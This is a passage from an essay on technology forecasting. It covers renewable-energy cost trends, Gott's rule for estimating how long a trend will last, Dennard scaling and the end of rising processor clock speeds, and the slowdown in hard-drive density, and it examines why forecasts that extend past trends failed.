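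The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their middle forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. But both methods were too pessimistic. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from an Italian climate research centre, reports that the middle forecasts were above the actual 2019 cost in five of six cases. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that widespread policies and social and market forces changed the structure of the energy sector, which sped up progress.

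This test is small, covering six related technologies, one end year and spans of at most ten years, and a policy that helps solar probably helps batteries too. Its result fits poorly with Farmer and Lafond's finding of slightly slower progress at long spans, though the two studies cover different technologies and periods. Given both results, I would not assume that trend forecasts err more in one direction than the other.

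Experts do poorly when they estimate future costs directly. For several decades, American forecasts of nuclear power costs were too low by about a factor of three. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a more promising method, in which experts judge how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising, and analysts then look up how fast technologies of that type have improved. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83% to 100% of the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs.

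Rocket launch costs may be another case of a trend speeding up. *From Sputnik to Starship* reports a statistical test suggesting that launch costs have fallen faster per unit of experience since 2010. Its central forecast is therefore based on the growth in launches since then, and has the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit falling from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040. A forecaster who doubted the break and kept the older data would get a different answer.

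Building a slowdown into the forecast from the start does not help much either. Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond S-curves*, found that S-curve forecasts had errors about as large as those of a simple method that extrapolates a series from its own recent changes. They recommend the simple method.

### A total can slow down although no part of it does

Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, used about 20,000 data points from dozens of countries to split the cost of solar and wind electricity into components. The cost of solar modules and the other costs of building a solar farm, such as installation and permits, have each fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. For onshore wind, turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year, while the other building costs have not fallen.

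The wind trend must therefore slow, even if both of its parts continue as before. If a total has two equal parts, one falling by 4% a year and the other constant, the total at first falls by 2% a year. After 17 years the falling part is half its original size and makes up a third of the total, which now falls by 1.3% a year. After 34 years the rate is 0.8%. A backtest on the total would look fine for a long time because the slowdown is gradual.

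Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind to reach $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 as it approaches a floor of about $35, while solar falls to about $8. They suggest the two differ because turbines became cheaper per unit of power largely by getting bigger, and bigger turbines are harder to put up, while solar panels have stayed about the same size. They checked the floor by removing the latest data and forecasting again, and the results were statistically equivalent. For the worldwide trends, they rely on earlier tests across many technologies, because two short series are too few for a meaningful test.

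The wind floor already looks hard to reconcile with other data. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora 2026), a report from the International Renewable Energy Agency, puts the average for new onshore wind in 2025 at $33. That average gives larger markets more weight, and China is a large market with low costs. When Baumgärtner and Farmer gave every country equal weight, the average for 2022 was $112. To judge whether a trend has reached its floor, we first need to know which countries' costs the average mostly reflects.

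In Dardour and colleagues' figures, the cost of solar electricity fell about 16% a year, from $408 per megawatt-hour in 2010 to $43 in 2023, then stopped falling, at $43 in 2024 and $44 in 2025. Yearly shocks in that record are small, around 0.07 in natural log units. Farmer and Lafond's formula, with autocorrelation, gives a typical two-year forecast error of about 0.12, but the 2025 cost was about 0.37 above the trend, three times as much.

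That is too large to dismiss as scatter, but two years is a short time for judging whether a change will last. The report links the flat average to higher financing costs in China after market reforms, and costs fell in 10 of the 15 largest markets in 2025. It also describes solar and onshore wind as maturing technologies whose costs have begun to stabilise, and forecasts slower declines up to 2035. Baumgärtner and Farmer, writing four months later, expect the exponential fall to continue, and both forecasts fit the record up to 2025.

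### Why nobody can quote the share of broken trends

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many technology trends broke across a broad sample. Farmer and Lafond mention clear examples but don't count them. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) ranks six rules by how well they forecast the costs of 62 technologies, but it doesn't count broken trends either.

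The share of trends that later broke depends heavily on how a break is defined. Over an unlimited span the share is 100%, since, as LessWrong's *technological forecasting* notes, every real exponential eventually stops. Over a fixed span, it depends on how much slowing counts as a break, and some trends will look broken by luck alone. The table gives the share of technologies that would seem to have broken even though their underlying rate never changed. It compares one period with the next, assuming a 10% yearly fall in cost, K = 0.10 and θ = 0.63.

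| What counts as a break | Two successive 10-year periods | Two successive 20-year periods |
|---|---|---|
| Progress at least a quarter slower | about 31% | about 25% |
| Progress at least half slower | about 14% | about 7% |
| No fall in cost at all | about 1% | under 0.1% |

If a survey found that 14% of such trends had halved their pace from one decade to the next, this would be no evidence of real breaks. If it found 40%, most of the apparent breaks would probably be real.

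A forecaster who wants a starting probability that a trend will level off, such as the 30% in the earlier S-curve example, therefore can't look it up. The studies support only the narrower claim that, over spans of up to about ten years, technologies that were getting cheaper have mostly kept getting cheaper, at rates that stayed within wide error ranges. Evidence about longer spans is thin and comes mostly from technologies that were still improving when their records ended.

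### Guessing from a trend's age

Without a count, some forecasters fall back on a rule that needs only the trend's age. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made it well known in the 1990s. If a trend has lasted T years, then

probability that it lasts at least t more years = T / (T + t).

Suppose the trend has lasted T years so far and will last L years in total, and today is a random moment in its life. Then the fraction of its life that has passed, T/L, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least t more years if L is at least T + t, or equivalently if T/L is at most T/(T + t). The probability of that is T/(T + t). A trend therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has, and a 20-year-old trend has about a 5% chance of ending in the next year.

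The rule gives young trends sensibly low odds. It would have given Moore's 1965 forecast, which extended about six years of history by ten, a 38% chance. But in 2003, when clock speeds and transistor counts had both been growing for 32 years, it would have given each trend a 76% chance of lasting another decade. Clock speeds were about to stall, and anyone who knew about the heat inside processors had good reason to treat the two trends differently. The rule doesn't take that knowledge into account.

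The rule's central assumption, that people ask about trends at random moments, is also doubtful. They ask once a trend has become famous or shows signs of trouble, and in the second case it probably has less time left than the rule implies. A trend heading for a fixed ceiling also gets closer to its end every year, yet the rule treats each extra year as a sign of durability.

The estimate also depends on the starting date. Farmer and Lafond's solar prices go back to 1956, but their yearly data start around 1980. As of 2013, the rule gives the trend a 77% chance of lasting until 2030 if it is counted from 1956, and 66% if it is counted from 1980. Neither figure conflicts with their 95% chance of a lower price in 2030, because a trend can break and still leave the price far below where it started. For trends only a few years old, such as the one in AI time horizons, moving the start by a year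 or two changes the estimate even more.

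## Dennard scaling and clock speed: a law whose conditions stopped holding

Clock speeds and transistor counts, which Gott's rule could not distinguish in 2003, are a good test of premise 3, the claim that whatever kept a trend going is still in place. In 1974, IBM researchers published the conditions for making chips faster, including the one that later failed.

Those conditions are called Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. They describe how to shrink transistors without making the chip hotter.

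### Dennard's rule, step by step

In a transistor, current flows through a short channel between two terminals, and a voltage on a third terminal, the gate, turns the flow on or off. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the channel. The threshold voltage is the gate voltage at which the transistor turns on.

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when a designer divides every dimension and every voltage by the same factor κ, and multiplies the concentration of impurities in the silicon by κ. The rest follows from the basic equations of the device:

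1. The electric field is voltage divided by distance. Both fall by κ, so the field stays the same and electrons move at the same speed.
2. The current per unit of channel width stays the same, but the channel is κ times narrower, so the current falls by κ.
3. The capacitance, which is the charge the circuit must hold per volt, is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness. Area falls by κ² and thickness by κ, so capacitance falls by κ.
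4. The switching delay is the charge to be moved divided by the current, or CV/I. That is (1/κ)(1/κ)/(1/κ), so delay falls by κ.
5. Power is voltage times current, so it falls by κ².
6. Each transistor takes up κ² less area, so κ² as many fit in the same space. The power per unit of area is κ² × 1/κ² = 1, which means that it does not change.

With κ = 1.4, roughly one generation of manufacturing technology, a chip maker gets twice as many transistors in the same area, each 1.4 times as fast. In the paper's words, "the cooling problem is essentially unchanged."

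Dennard and his co-authors also built two sets of transistors, one with gate insulators 1,000 ångströms thick and the other with 200, so κ was 5. The channel shrank from about 5 millionths of a metre to 1. When they plotted the small transistors' currents on axes scaled down fivefold, the curves closely matched those of the large ones, and the threshold voltage had also fallen by a factor of five. Electrons moved about 10% less freely in the more heavily treated silicon, a small departure from the theory. This is better evidence than a line fitted to past data, because the rule was derived from physics and then passed a laboratory test. But the test covered only one fivefold shrink, at voltages where the exception to the rule did little harm.

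### What happens when the voltage stays fixed

The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to CV²f, where C is capacitance, V is the supply voltage and f is how often it switches. Under Dennard's rule, this power changes by a factor of (1/κ)(1/κ²)(κ) = 1/κ² each generation, as in step 5. If the voltage stays fixed while everything else scales as before, the factor becomes (1/κ)(1)(κ) = 1, so power per transistor doesn't fall. With κ² times as many transistors in the same area, power per area then rises by a factor of κ², which means it roughly doubles every generation for κ = 1.4.

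| Change per generation, κ = 1.4 | Voltage falls by κ | Voltage fixed, clock rises by κ | Voltage and clock both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | ÷ 2.7 | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | no change |
| Power per transistor | ÷ 2 | no change | ÷ 1.4 |
| Transistors per area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Power per area | no change | × 2 | × 1.4 |

Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, gave the same rule for fixed voltage and projected that power density would rise fourfold in two generations. The last column of the table shows that even without faster clocks, chips get hotter each generation if all the new transistors switch as often as the old ones did.

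### Why the voltage stopped falling

Dennard's rule needs the threshold voltage to fall along with the supply voltage. A transistor below its threshold is never completely off, though. Electrons have random thermal energy, and a few always have enough to get across the channel. This leakage depends exponentially on the threshold voltage:

leakage ∝ 10^(−V_T/S),

where V_T is the threshold and S is the change in voltage that changes the leakage tenfold. S is proportional to the temperature and has a floor of about 0.06 volts at room temperature. Shrinking the transistor does not lower that floor, because the thermal energy of an electron doesn't depend on the size of the device. At the temperatures inside a working processor, the IBM paper from 2006 treats 0.1 volts as worth about a factor of ten in leakage.

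Rough arithmetic shows how suddenly this can start to matter. The large transistor in the 1974 paper had a threshold of about 2 volts. With S = 0.1, its leakage when off was 20 powers of ten below the current at the threshold, which made leakage by this route negligible. The version that was five times smaller had a threshold of 0.4 volts and leaked one ten-thousandth of its threshold current. Another fivefold shrink would bring the threshold to 0.08 volts, and the transistor would leak about a sixth of its threshold current when off.

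The problem of leakage could be predicted from the transistor equations, but a retrodiction could not have found it. While threshold voltages were high, leakage added almost nothing to a processor's power, so records of power, speed or density from those years contained almost no trace of it.

Dennard and his colleagues stated the exception in their 1974 paper, writing that below the threshold the device characteristics "fail to scale". They considered dividing the absolute temperature by κ as well, which for κ = 5 would mean running the chip at about 60 kelvin, or −213 °C. They rejected the idea because electrons move much more freely in cold silicon, which would spoil the rule for the current. Chips designed for room temperature would therefore have to tolerate the leakage. The researchers identified it as a particular concern for dynamic memory, which stores each bit as a small charge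 that can drain away, but did not say that it would one day limit processor speed.

The warning for processors came later, but still well before the break. Davari (1995), writing with Dennard and Ghavam Shahidi, set out two scenarios for the next ten years, one for the highest speed and one that gave up some speed for much lower power. They wrote that lowering the threshold along with the supply voltage would raise standby power substantially compared with active power. In the high-speed scenario, power density would rise fourfold. The low-power scenario came close to Dennard's original rule, so the paper presented chip makers with a choice between following the rule and pursuing speed.

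Taur (2002) described a second leak. By then, gate insulators were only a few atomic layers thick, and electrons could pass through them by quantum tunnelling.

Accounts from the middle of the decade agree that supply voltages had stopped falling in step with device size. In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, Horowitz, Alon and colleagues identify the fundamental problem as one Dennard had noted in 1974, that thermal energy does not shrink with the device. They found that supply voltages fell slowly if at all from the 130-nanometre generation of chips onwards, and that the slowdown began one generation earlier in the fastest processors. (Manufacturers name each generation after a feature size, and 130 nanometres dates from about 2001.) Dennard, Cai and Kumar place the turning point at 90 nanometres, with supplies of 1 to 1.2 volts, when lowering the supply and threshold voltages further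 would have increased the total power needed for a given speed.

Designers chose the threshold voltage by weighing leakage against switching power, and the best choice stopped changing, even though there was no voltage at which transistors stopped working. Horowitz and colleagues cite a result that the best balance has leakage at about 30% of switching power. They say the large rise in leakage in the newest chips was intentional because it kept total power down.

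### Real chips never quite followed the rule

Supply voltage did not always fall with feature size during the three decades when Dennard scaling is commonly said to have held before it broke down. Horowitz and colleagues report that supplies stayed at 5 volts through four generations, from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, while features shrank from 2 micrometres to half a micrometre. Processor makers could keep the voltage constant because they were moving to CMOS, a type of circuit that used roughly a tenth of the power of its predecessor.

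After that, voltage did fall, but Danowitz and colleagues estimate that it fell only in proportion to about the square root of feature size. At that rate, by CV²f, power per area rises by a factor of κ each generation even if clocks speed up only as much as the transistors do. Clocks sped up about twofold a generation instead of 1.4-fold, so power per area rose by a factor of κ², or about doubled.

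The measured power density of processors rose 32-fold between 1985, when Intel released the 80386, and 2005. Danowitz and colleagues calculated that it should have risen about 200-fold, because by the time of the Pentium 4 features had shrunk 16-fold, voltage had dropped fourfold and clock speeds had risen 200-fold. Better circuits kept the increase smaller, for instance by cutting the clock signal to idle parts of the chip. Danowitz and colleagues estimated that these improvements reduced power density about eightfold, and found that the saving had recently stopped growing.

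A retrodiction of Dennard's rule that power per area stays constant would have failed badly on 1990s processors. The weaker claim that smaller transistors are faster and use less energy per switch held up. The smooth clock-speed trend depended on using up the finite gap between the heat a chip gave off and the heat an affordable cooler could carry away, and a chart of clock speeds doesn't show how much of that gap is left.

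### Where the clock speed came from

Each tick of a processor's clock has to last long enough for the slowest step of its work to finish. The clock speed is therefore

f = 1 / (gates in a row per step × delay per gate).

Designers can raise clock speed by making each gate faster, as Dennard scaling does, or by putting fewer gates in each step. The second method, called pipelining, divides the handling of an instruction into more and shorter stages, like the stations on an assembly line. The 80386 had two stages, and the Prescott version of the Pentium 4 had more than 30.

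According to *System Drivers* (2001), part of the chip industry's shared International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, the top clock speed had doubled with each generation, with faster transistors and shorter steps each contributing a factor of about 1.4. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that if clock speeds had risen only as fast as gate speeds, processors in 2012 would have run at around 500 MHz, about a sixth of their actual speed.

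Faster transistors and shorter steps both raised clock speed, but they had different limits. The roadmap gave the length of a step in units of one standard gate delay, the time an inverter takes to drive four copies of itself. A step took 32 of these units in the 180-nanometre generation and 26 in the next. The practical minimum was 14 to 16, because a processor must be able to add two numbers or fetch data from its nearest memory in one step. Each extra stage also needs a circuit to hold its result, which adds two or three units of delay without contributing to the computation. Going from 26 units to 16 would raise clock speed by a factor of 1.6, less than a generation and a half of progress at the old pace.

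Half of the clock trend was therefore about to end regardless of heat, and the roadmap accounted for this. Its model continued the historic rate until the step length reached 16 units, during the 90-nanometre generation, after which clock speeds would advance only as fast as the transistors. Treating the parts of the trend separately produced a good forecast of this break. The forecast for the other part was wrong because the model assumed that chips would keep using their transistors at full speed.

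Danowitz and colleagues found that gates kept getting faster after clock speeds stalled. Designers used the extra speed to do more work in each clock cycle, because short cycles use too much energy. A chart of gate delay would show no break when clock speeds leveled off.

### The forecasts of 10 GHz

In February 2000, Intel announced that its chairman, Andrew Grove, had demonstrated a 1.5 GHz chip (Intel, 2000). Its first 1 GHz systems were about to go on sale in limited quantities. That December, AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt*, an article on a hardware review site, forecast that the Pentium 4 design would reach 8 to 10 GHz within five years. The forecast relied on a manufacturing process that Intel planned for 2005 and a supply voltage of about 0.85 volts.

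This was roughly the trend line, since a 1.5 GHz chip that doubles its speed every two years reaches 8.5 GHz after five. The forecast also depended on the voltage continuing to fall. Its title stated that condition, which makes it a better forecast than most because readers could check the condition as well as the conclusion.

Intel was no more cautious. In 2002, IT World Canada reported that Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, said in a speech in Tokyo that he expected desktop processors to reach 15 GHz by 2010. Intel had previously said that the Pentium 4 design could reach about 10 GHz.

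The roadmap's numbers are the most useful because they include a figure for each year and come from a large part of the industry. Kahng, who chaired the roadmap's design group, reproduces the 2001 edition's tables in *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002), and the trade site Design & Reuse gives the 1999 edition's figures. The last column gives the fastest desktop chip Intel was selling by the end of each year.

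| Year | 1999 edition, GHz | 2001 edition, GHz | Fastest Intel desktop chip, GHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 2003 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 2004 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 2005 | 4.15 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| 2007 | – | 6.7 | under 4 |
| 2010 | – | 11.5 | under 4 |
| 2016 | – | 28.8 | under 4.5 |

The 2001 edition's forecasts were published in advance, and someone scoring them at the end of 2004 would have found them becoming more accurate. They were about a quarter too low for 2002 and within about 5% for 2003 and 2004. But the forecast for 2005 was 36% too high, and the forecast for 2010 was off by a factor of three. The 2001 edition had also raised the previous edition's forecasts for 2003 to 2005, just before the trend broke.

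Intel, meanwhile, was hedging by September 2002, when its president, Paul Otellini, conceded at a conference that speed might not be everything (Fay 2002, *Intel says there's more to like than speed*). At the same event Intel demonstrated a prototype Pentium 4 that ran at up to 4.7 GHz, but the company never sold a Pentium 4 faster than 3.8 GHz. In May 2004 it cancelled Tejas, the design meant to follow Prescott, and that October it dropped its plans for a 4 GHz Pentium 4. Between those two decisions, Otellini told developers that chips with two or more processor cores were one of two "inflection points" facing the industry (Intel, *Keynote Transcript*).

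Shrinking transistors had stopped improving chips in the usual way. TU Wien's *CPU clock speed* notes that makers were still releasing faster 130-nanometre chips, including a 3.46 GHz Pentium 4, long after the 90-nanometre generation had arrived, because the gains from the smaller transistors came late.

Clock speeds have risen slowly since. The fastest desktop chips can now run well above 4 GHz for short periods, and in 2024 Intel released one that could briefly reach 6.2 GHz. That is a little over a fifth of the speed the roadmap had projected for 2016.

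### Did the roadmap's authors really expect 28.8 GHz?

The generous reading is that these were targets. Kahng lists "Requirement" versus "Prediction" among the roadmap's built-in tensions. The roadmap was meant to tell equipment and materials suppliers what the industry would need, and it used "red brick" for a requirement with no known solution.

The tables support this reading, because they account for leakage. In them, the supply voltage of fast processors falls from 1.2 volts in 2001 to a projected 0.4 in 2016, and the threshold voltage falls almost to zero, from 0.19 volts to 0.003. The leakage current would rise a thousandfold, from 0.01 to 10 microamps per micrometre of transistor width. In 2001 a transistor that was on carried about 90,000 times as much current as one that was off, and by 2016 the ratio would be about 150.

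ITRS also calculated that by the end of the roadmap, the heat from a processor built with existing techniques would exceed what its packaging could handle by more than 20 times. This estimate appeared in the same edition as the 28.8 GHz projection, so it is hard to call the stall unforeseen, but ITRS did not treat the excess heat as a reason to lower the projection. The 2001 edition's reasons why clock speeds could no longer double each generation all concerned the length of a step. ITRS added a power limit to that list only in 2007, and it then cut the expected growth in clock speed to about 8% a year.

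Readers outside the industry had even less chance of telling a target from a prediction. One result is the chart for Kurzweil's book, where the roadmap's figures continue the observed record without a gap.

One forecast in Kahng's slides did come out right. An earlier update had included a scenario "w/o Innovation", in which clock speeds doubled every four years until 2005 and every six years after that. It gives 3.4 GHz for 2011, the speed of Intel's main desktop chip early that year. The scenario was right partly by accident. It put clock speeds at 1.2 GHz in 2003, when the real figure was 3.2 GHz, but actual speeds then barely rose and the scenario caught up. Anyone scoring forecasts in 2003 would have rejected it and kept the one that was about to fail.

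### Transistor counts kept growing

In the same speech, Gelsinger also predicted that his 15 GHz chip of 2010 would have a billion transistors. In March 2010 Intel released a desktop processor, the Core i7-980X, with 1.17 billion transistors and a clock speed of 3.3 GHz. His transistor forecast was close, but his clock speed forecast was more than four times too high, even though he made both with the same access to Intel's plans.

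Transistor count and clock speed depend on different things. Manufacturers could keep shrinking transistors, and so raise the count, without lowering the voltage. Danowitz and colleagues report that in the 25 years after the 80386, the area of a transistor shrank by a factor of almost 4,000 and the count per processor rose 16,000-fold. Part of the difference came from chips growing from 103 square millimetres to as much as 296.

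Heat limits how many transistors can switch at once and how often, but designers have ways to work within that limit. Much of a modern processor is memory, where only a small fraction of the transistors switch at any moment. Designers can also turn off idle blocks and replace one fast core with several slower ones. ITRS gives the arithmetic for slower cores in a footnote. Two cores running at half the clock speed and half the voltage do the same total work as one core at full speed, and CV²f comes to 2 × ¼ × ½, a quarter of the power. But if the voltage can't fall, two half-speed cores use as much power as one fast core, so the move to many cores delayed the power problem without restoring Dennard scaling. It also helps only with work that software can divide up.

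Dennard, Cai and Kumar estimated that in moving from the 65-nanometre generation to the 32-nanometre one, with a modest cut in voltage, a maker could fit four times as many processors on a chip at the same total power, each about 32% faster. Under the original rule, those two generations would have doubled the speed.

The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*, a 2026 blog post, argues that transistor counts could not have grown for decades without Dennard scaling, because the chips would have melted. That is fair for the period when every transistor got faster each generation and designers wanted to use all of them, but it is too strong as a claim about transistor counts in general. By the post's own account, Dennard scaling halted in 2007, and transistors kept shrinking afterwards, though more slowly since about 2014.

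How much one trend's failure should worry people about a related trend depends on which steps of the derivation each relied on. In 2005, a forecaster who had just seen clock speeds stall might reasonably have lowered their forecast for transistor counts too, since both trends came from smaller transistors. But growth in clock speed at constant heat needed all six steps of Dennard's derivation, while growth in transistor counts needed only the part of step 6 about area.

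### Why a published warning did so little

Leakage was one of several obstacles on record, and engineers got past the others, so reading the 1974 paper more carefully might not have helped forecasters.

The same paper's second table covers wires. When a wire shrinks in every dimension, its resistance rises by a factor of κ, so signals take just as long to travel along it while the transistors at either end get faster. The current density also rises by a factor of κ, which wears the wire out. A reader in 1974 could have thought wires a more serious problem for fast processors than leakage, since the leakage warning mentioned only memory. But the 2001 roadmap left wires out of its calculation of the minimum clock period. Designers had learned to spread a signal's trip along a long wire over several clock cycles.

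Tunnelling through the gate insulator looked just as threatening. In 2006 Dennard, Cai and Kumar wrote that insulators could get no thinner unless a new kind of material succeeded. That happened in 2007, when hafnium-based insulators went into production. Hafnium compounds hold more charge for the same thickness, so the layer could be thick enough to block tunnelling and still control the channel.

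So an engineer in 2001 who said that the industry had always found a way around published obstacles was right about the record. That record was a kind of held-out test, applied to problems instead of prices. As with all such tests, past success was little evidence of whether engineers would overcome the next obstacle.

The obstacles differed in a way that someone could have pointed out at the time. Engineers can change wires and insulators by using better layouts or materials. But the energy of an electron at room temperature is fixed, so no choice of material or layout gets S below 0.06 volts in a conventional transistor at that temperature. The options were to cool the chip, invent a different kind of switch or stop lowering the voltage, and the last was by far the cheapest.

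Even with that distinction, the end of the clock trend was hard to date. It depended on how much leakage customers would tolerate, how much heat a cheap fan could remove, and how many circuit improvements were left. The eightfold saving from better circuits that Danowitz and colleagues measured offsets three doublings of power density, or about three generations at the pace of the 1990s. A forecaster who knew the physics perfectly but missed those savings would have predicted the end of the trend at least six years too early.

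## Hard-drive density: a rate kept up by one recording technique after another

Hard-drive engineers kept areal density, the number of bits per square inch of disk, rising for much longer than chip designers kept clock speeds rising. Whenever one recording technique neared its limit, they introduced another, and density rose by more than 40% a year on average for half a century.

*Seventy Years of Disk Drives* (Kryder, 2006) reports that IBM's first disk drive, from 1956, held 5 megabytes on fifty 24-inch disks, at 2,000 bits per square inch. Mark Kryder was a senior executive at the drive maker Seagate when he wrote it. *Kryder's Law*, a 2005 profile of him in Scientific American, gave the density that year as 100 billion bits per square inch. That is a 50-million-fold rise in 49 years, or about 44% a year. The trend took its name from the article's title and slowed sharply about five years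 after the article appeared.

The rate was never steady. The first two rows of the table come from the Computer History Museum's *2014*, and the others come from Lantz (2024) in *The Future of Tape*.

| Period | Growth per year | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–1971 | about 50% | early improvements to the first design |
| 1971–1991 | about 25% | little; existing techniques matured |
| 1991–1998 | 55% | magnetoresistive read heads |
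| 1998–2002 | 108% | more sensitive heads, new disk coatings |
| 2003–2009 | 39% | perpendicular recording |
| 2009–2018 | 7.6% | shingled tracks, more disks per drive |
| 2018–2023 | 2.6% | still more disks per drive |

Mark Lantz manages tape research at IBM, and tape competes with disk, so he has a reason to emphasize disk's problems. But the Computer History Museum's *2023* also describes growth since about 2010 as single-digit.

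By 2009, the growth rate of density had changed four times, rising twice and falling twice. A forecaster in 1971 who extended the 50% annual rate for 20 years would have overestimated density by a factor of about 38. One in 1991 who extended the 25% rate to 2002 would have underestimated it by a factor of about 35. A rule of "about 40%" fits the record from 1956 to 2009 well only because these errors cancel over long periods. The average reflects how often new techniques arrived and how much each one raised density, so anyone who extended it was also forecasting future inventions and when they would arrive.

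### Three demands that conflict

A disk's magnetic coating consists of tiny grains, and a bit is a patch of grains that mostly point the same way. The fewer grains there are in a patch, the noisier the signal, so when engineers shrink the bits they have to shrink the grains too. Lantz sets out the difficulty in three relations, where V is the volume of a grain and K measures how strongly its material resists a change of direction:

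signal-to-noise ratio ∝ 1/V

energy barrier against an accidental flip ∝ K · V

magnetic field needed to write ∝ K

Small grains give a clean signal, but their energy barrier is low, so heat can flip them at random. A material with a higher anisotropy K restores the barrier, but the head then needs a stronger field to write. Halving a grain's volume requires doubling K to keep the same barrier, which doubles the field needed. According to Lantz, disk heads already produce the largest fields that known materials allow.

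The standard formula for how long a grain keeps its direction shows how abruptly heat becomes a problem:

time ≈ t₀ · e^(barrier / thermal energy),

where t₀ is around a billionth of a second. With a barrier 60 times the thermal energy, a grain holds its direction for about 3.6 billion years. Halve its volume without changing the material, and it lasts about three hours. As with leakage in transistors, the effect is exponential, so density records from the 1980s, when grains were large, contain no sign of it.

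### What each technique added

Hard-drive density grew faster in the 1990s because read heads improved. A magnetoresistive head senses a bit through a change in its electrical resistance, which lets it pick up weaker signals than the older coil could. Grochowski and Halem (2003), in *Technological impact of magnetic hard disk drives on storage systems*, date the rise in annual growth from 25% to 60% to these heads, and the start of growth near 100% to a more sensitive version. Better heads were enough to speed up growth because heat was not yet the main obstacle.

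Grochowski and Halem also noted that every past limit projected for disk density had proved wrong. Chip engineers could make the same argument about wires and insulators. Grochowski and Halem still expected density growth to slow from 100% a year, and growth did slow.

Perpendicular recording, which reached products in the mid-2000s, dealt with the writing problem. Older drives laid each bit's magnetisation flat along the disk. Standing it on end lets the head apply a stronger field, so makers can use sturdier material and smaller grains. In the 2005 profile, Kryder expected this to give 400 to 500 billion bits per square inch (gigabits, or Gb) within four years, and hoped for a trillion (a terabit, or Tb) in about six. The first forecast was good. The 2009 figure comes out between 430 and 570 Gb, working forward from the 60 Gb that Khan (2025), in *SMR and HAMR Advancing HDD Areal Density*,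 gives for 2003 and backward from Lantz's 1,260 Gb for 2023. Drives reached a terabit in 2014, about three years late.

According to the Computer History Museum, perpendicular recording by itself reaches its limit near 1.2 Tb. That is about 11 times the density at which it took over. At 40% a year, density grows 11-fold in seven years, so the industry needed a successor in volume production by about 2013 to stay on trend.

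Shingled recording arrived that year, but its gain was too small to fill the gap. A write head makes a wider track than a read head needs. Shingling writes each track partly over the edge of the one before, like shingles on a roof, and leaves a strip just wide enough to read. Khan cites a geometric model in which this multiplies density by 2.25 to 2.5. Grochowski and Goglia give a gain of only 15%, and drives on sale support the lower figure. In 2022, one maker's largest conventional drive held 22 terabytes (TB) and its shingled version held 26 TB, or 18% more. At the old pace, a gain of that size took about six months. Shingling also has a drawback, because changing 4 kilobytes can mean rewriting a band of 64 megabytes.

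Makers then increased capacity by adding disks. Tom's Hardware reported that the largest drives went from 10 TB in 2016 to 20 TB in 2021, while density rose much less and stayed at around 1.1 Tb per square inch for several years. Filling drives with helium reduced turbulence, which let makers fit thinner disks closer together. A chart of capacity per drive would have hidden much of the slowdown in density, just as bigger chips can hide a slowdown in transistor density. Lantz thinks there is effectively no room left for more disks in a standard drive.

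### The forecast for 2020

Kryder and Kim (2009) asked in *After Hard Drives—What Comes Next?* whether any new kind of memory could replace hard drives by 2020. They assumed that disk density would keep growing by about 40% a year. On that assumption, a 2.5-inch drive with two disks would store about 40 TB in 2020 and cost about $40.

Over ten years, growth of 40% a year multiplies density by about 29 (1.4¹⁰), while growth of 8% a year multiplies it by 2.2. The results differ by a factor of 13, and nearly all of the forecast's error came from the assumed growth rate.

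The assumption looked safe because it was close to the average rate since 1956 and almost identical to the rate of the previous six years, but by 2014 it had clearly failed. The Register's *Kryder's law craps out* (2014) pointed out that 2.5-inch drives still held about 500 gigabytes per disk, so reaching 20 TB per disk would take a 44-fold rise in six years. In 2020, the best drives stored 18 TB on nine of the larger 3.5-inch disks, so two disks would have held 4 TB, a tenth of the forecast. The forecast also implied a cost of $1 per terabyte, but the average in 2025 was still about $15, according to Lauhoff and Shahidi's *Data Storage Trends* (2026).

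*What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), a news report on the study, gives the forecast as 14 TB instead of 40 TB. A 500-gigabyte drive would reach about 14 TB after ten years of 40% annual growth, but that forecast would still have been more than three times too high.

Kryder and Kim's main conclusion held up anyway. They thought it would be hard for solid-state memory to match disk on cost per terabyte in 2020, and in 2025 flash still cost more than four times as much. They expected flash to stop scaling before 2020, but manufacturers began stacking its cells in layers, and its density has grown by about 31% a year since 2012. Disk's initial cost advantage of nearly ten to one was large enough to outweigh both their underestimate of flash and their overestimate of disk.

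### Why the successor came so late

In a 2006 talk, Kryder laid out the sequence of recording techniques the industry expected up to 2020: perpendicular recording, then heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR), then "patterned" disks with a separate magnetic island for each bit.

HAMR gets around the three-way conflict by using a laser in the head to heat a tiny spot on the disk until the material there loses most of its resistance to being magnetised. The head writes the bit with an ordinary field, and the spot cools in under a nanosecond. Makers can therefore use a material with a K so high that no head could write it at room temperature.

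Engineers at RCA filed a patent on the basic idea of heat-assisted magnetic recording in 1954. Seagate started work on it in the late 1990s and showed a prototype in 2012, about when a finished product would have been needed to keep density on its old trend. Selected customers received test samples in 2022, and volume shipments began around the start of 2025.

The engineering problems Lantz lists explain much of the delay. The disks need a new magnetic layer on glass, with a coating and lubricant that survive repeated heating. The heat has to stay within a spot only tens of nanometres wide, and the laser and the tiny antenna that focuses it have to last for the life of the drive. The first HAMR drives also held only 20 TB, no more than the best ordinary drives, so customers had little reason to pay for a riskier technology. Lantz estimated that HAMR would only become economical at around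 40 TB.

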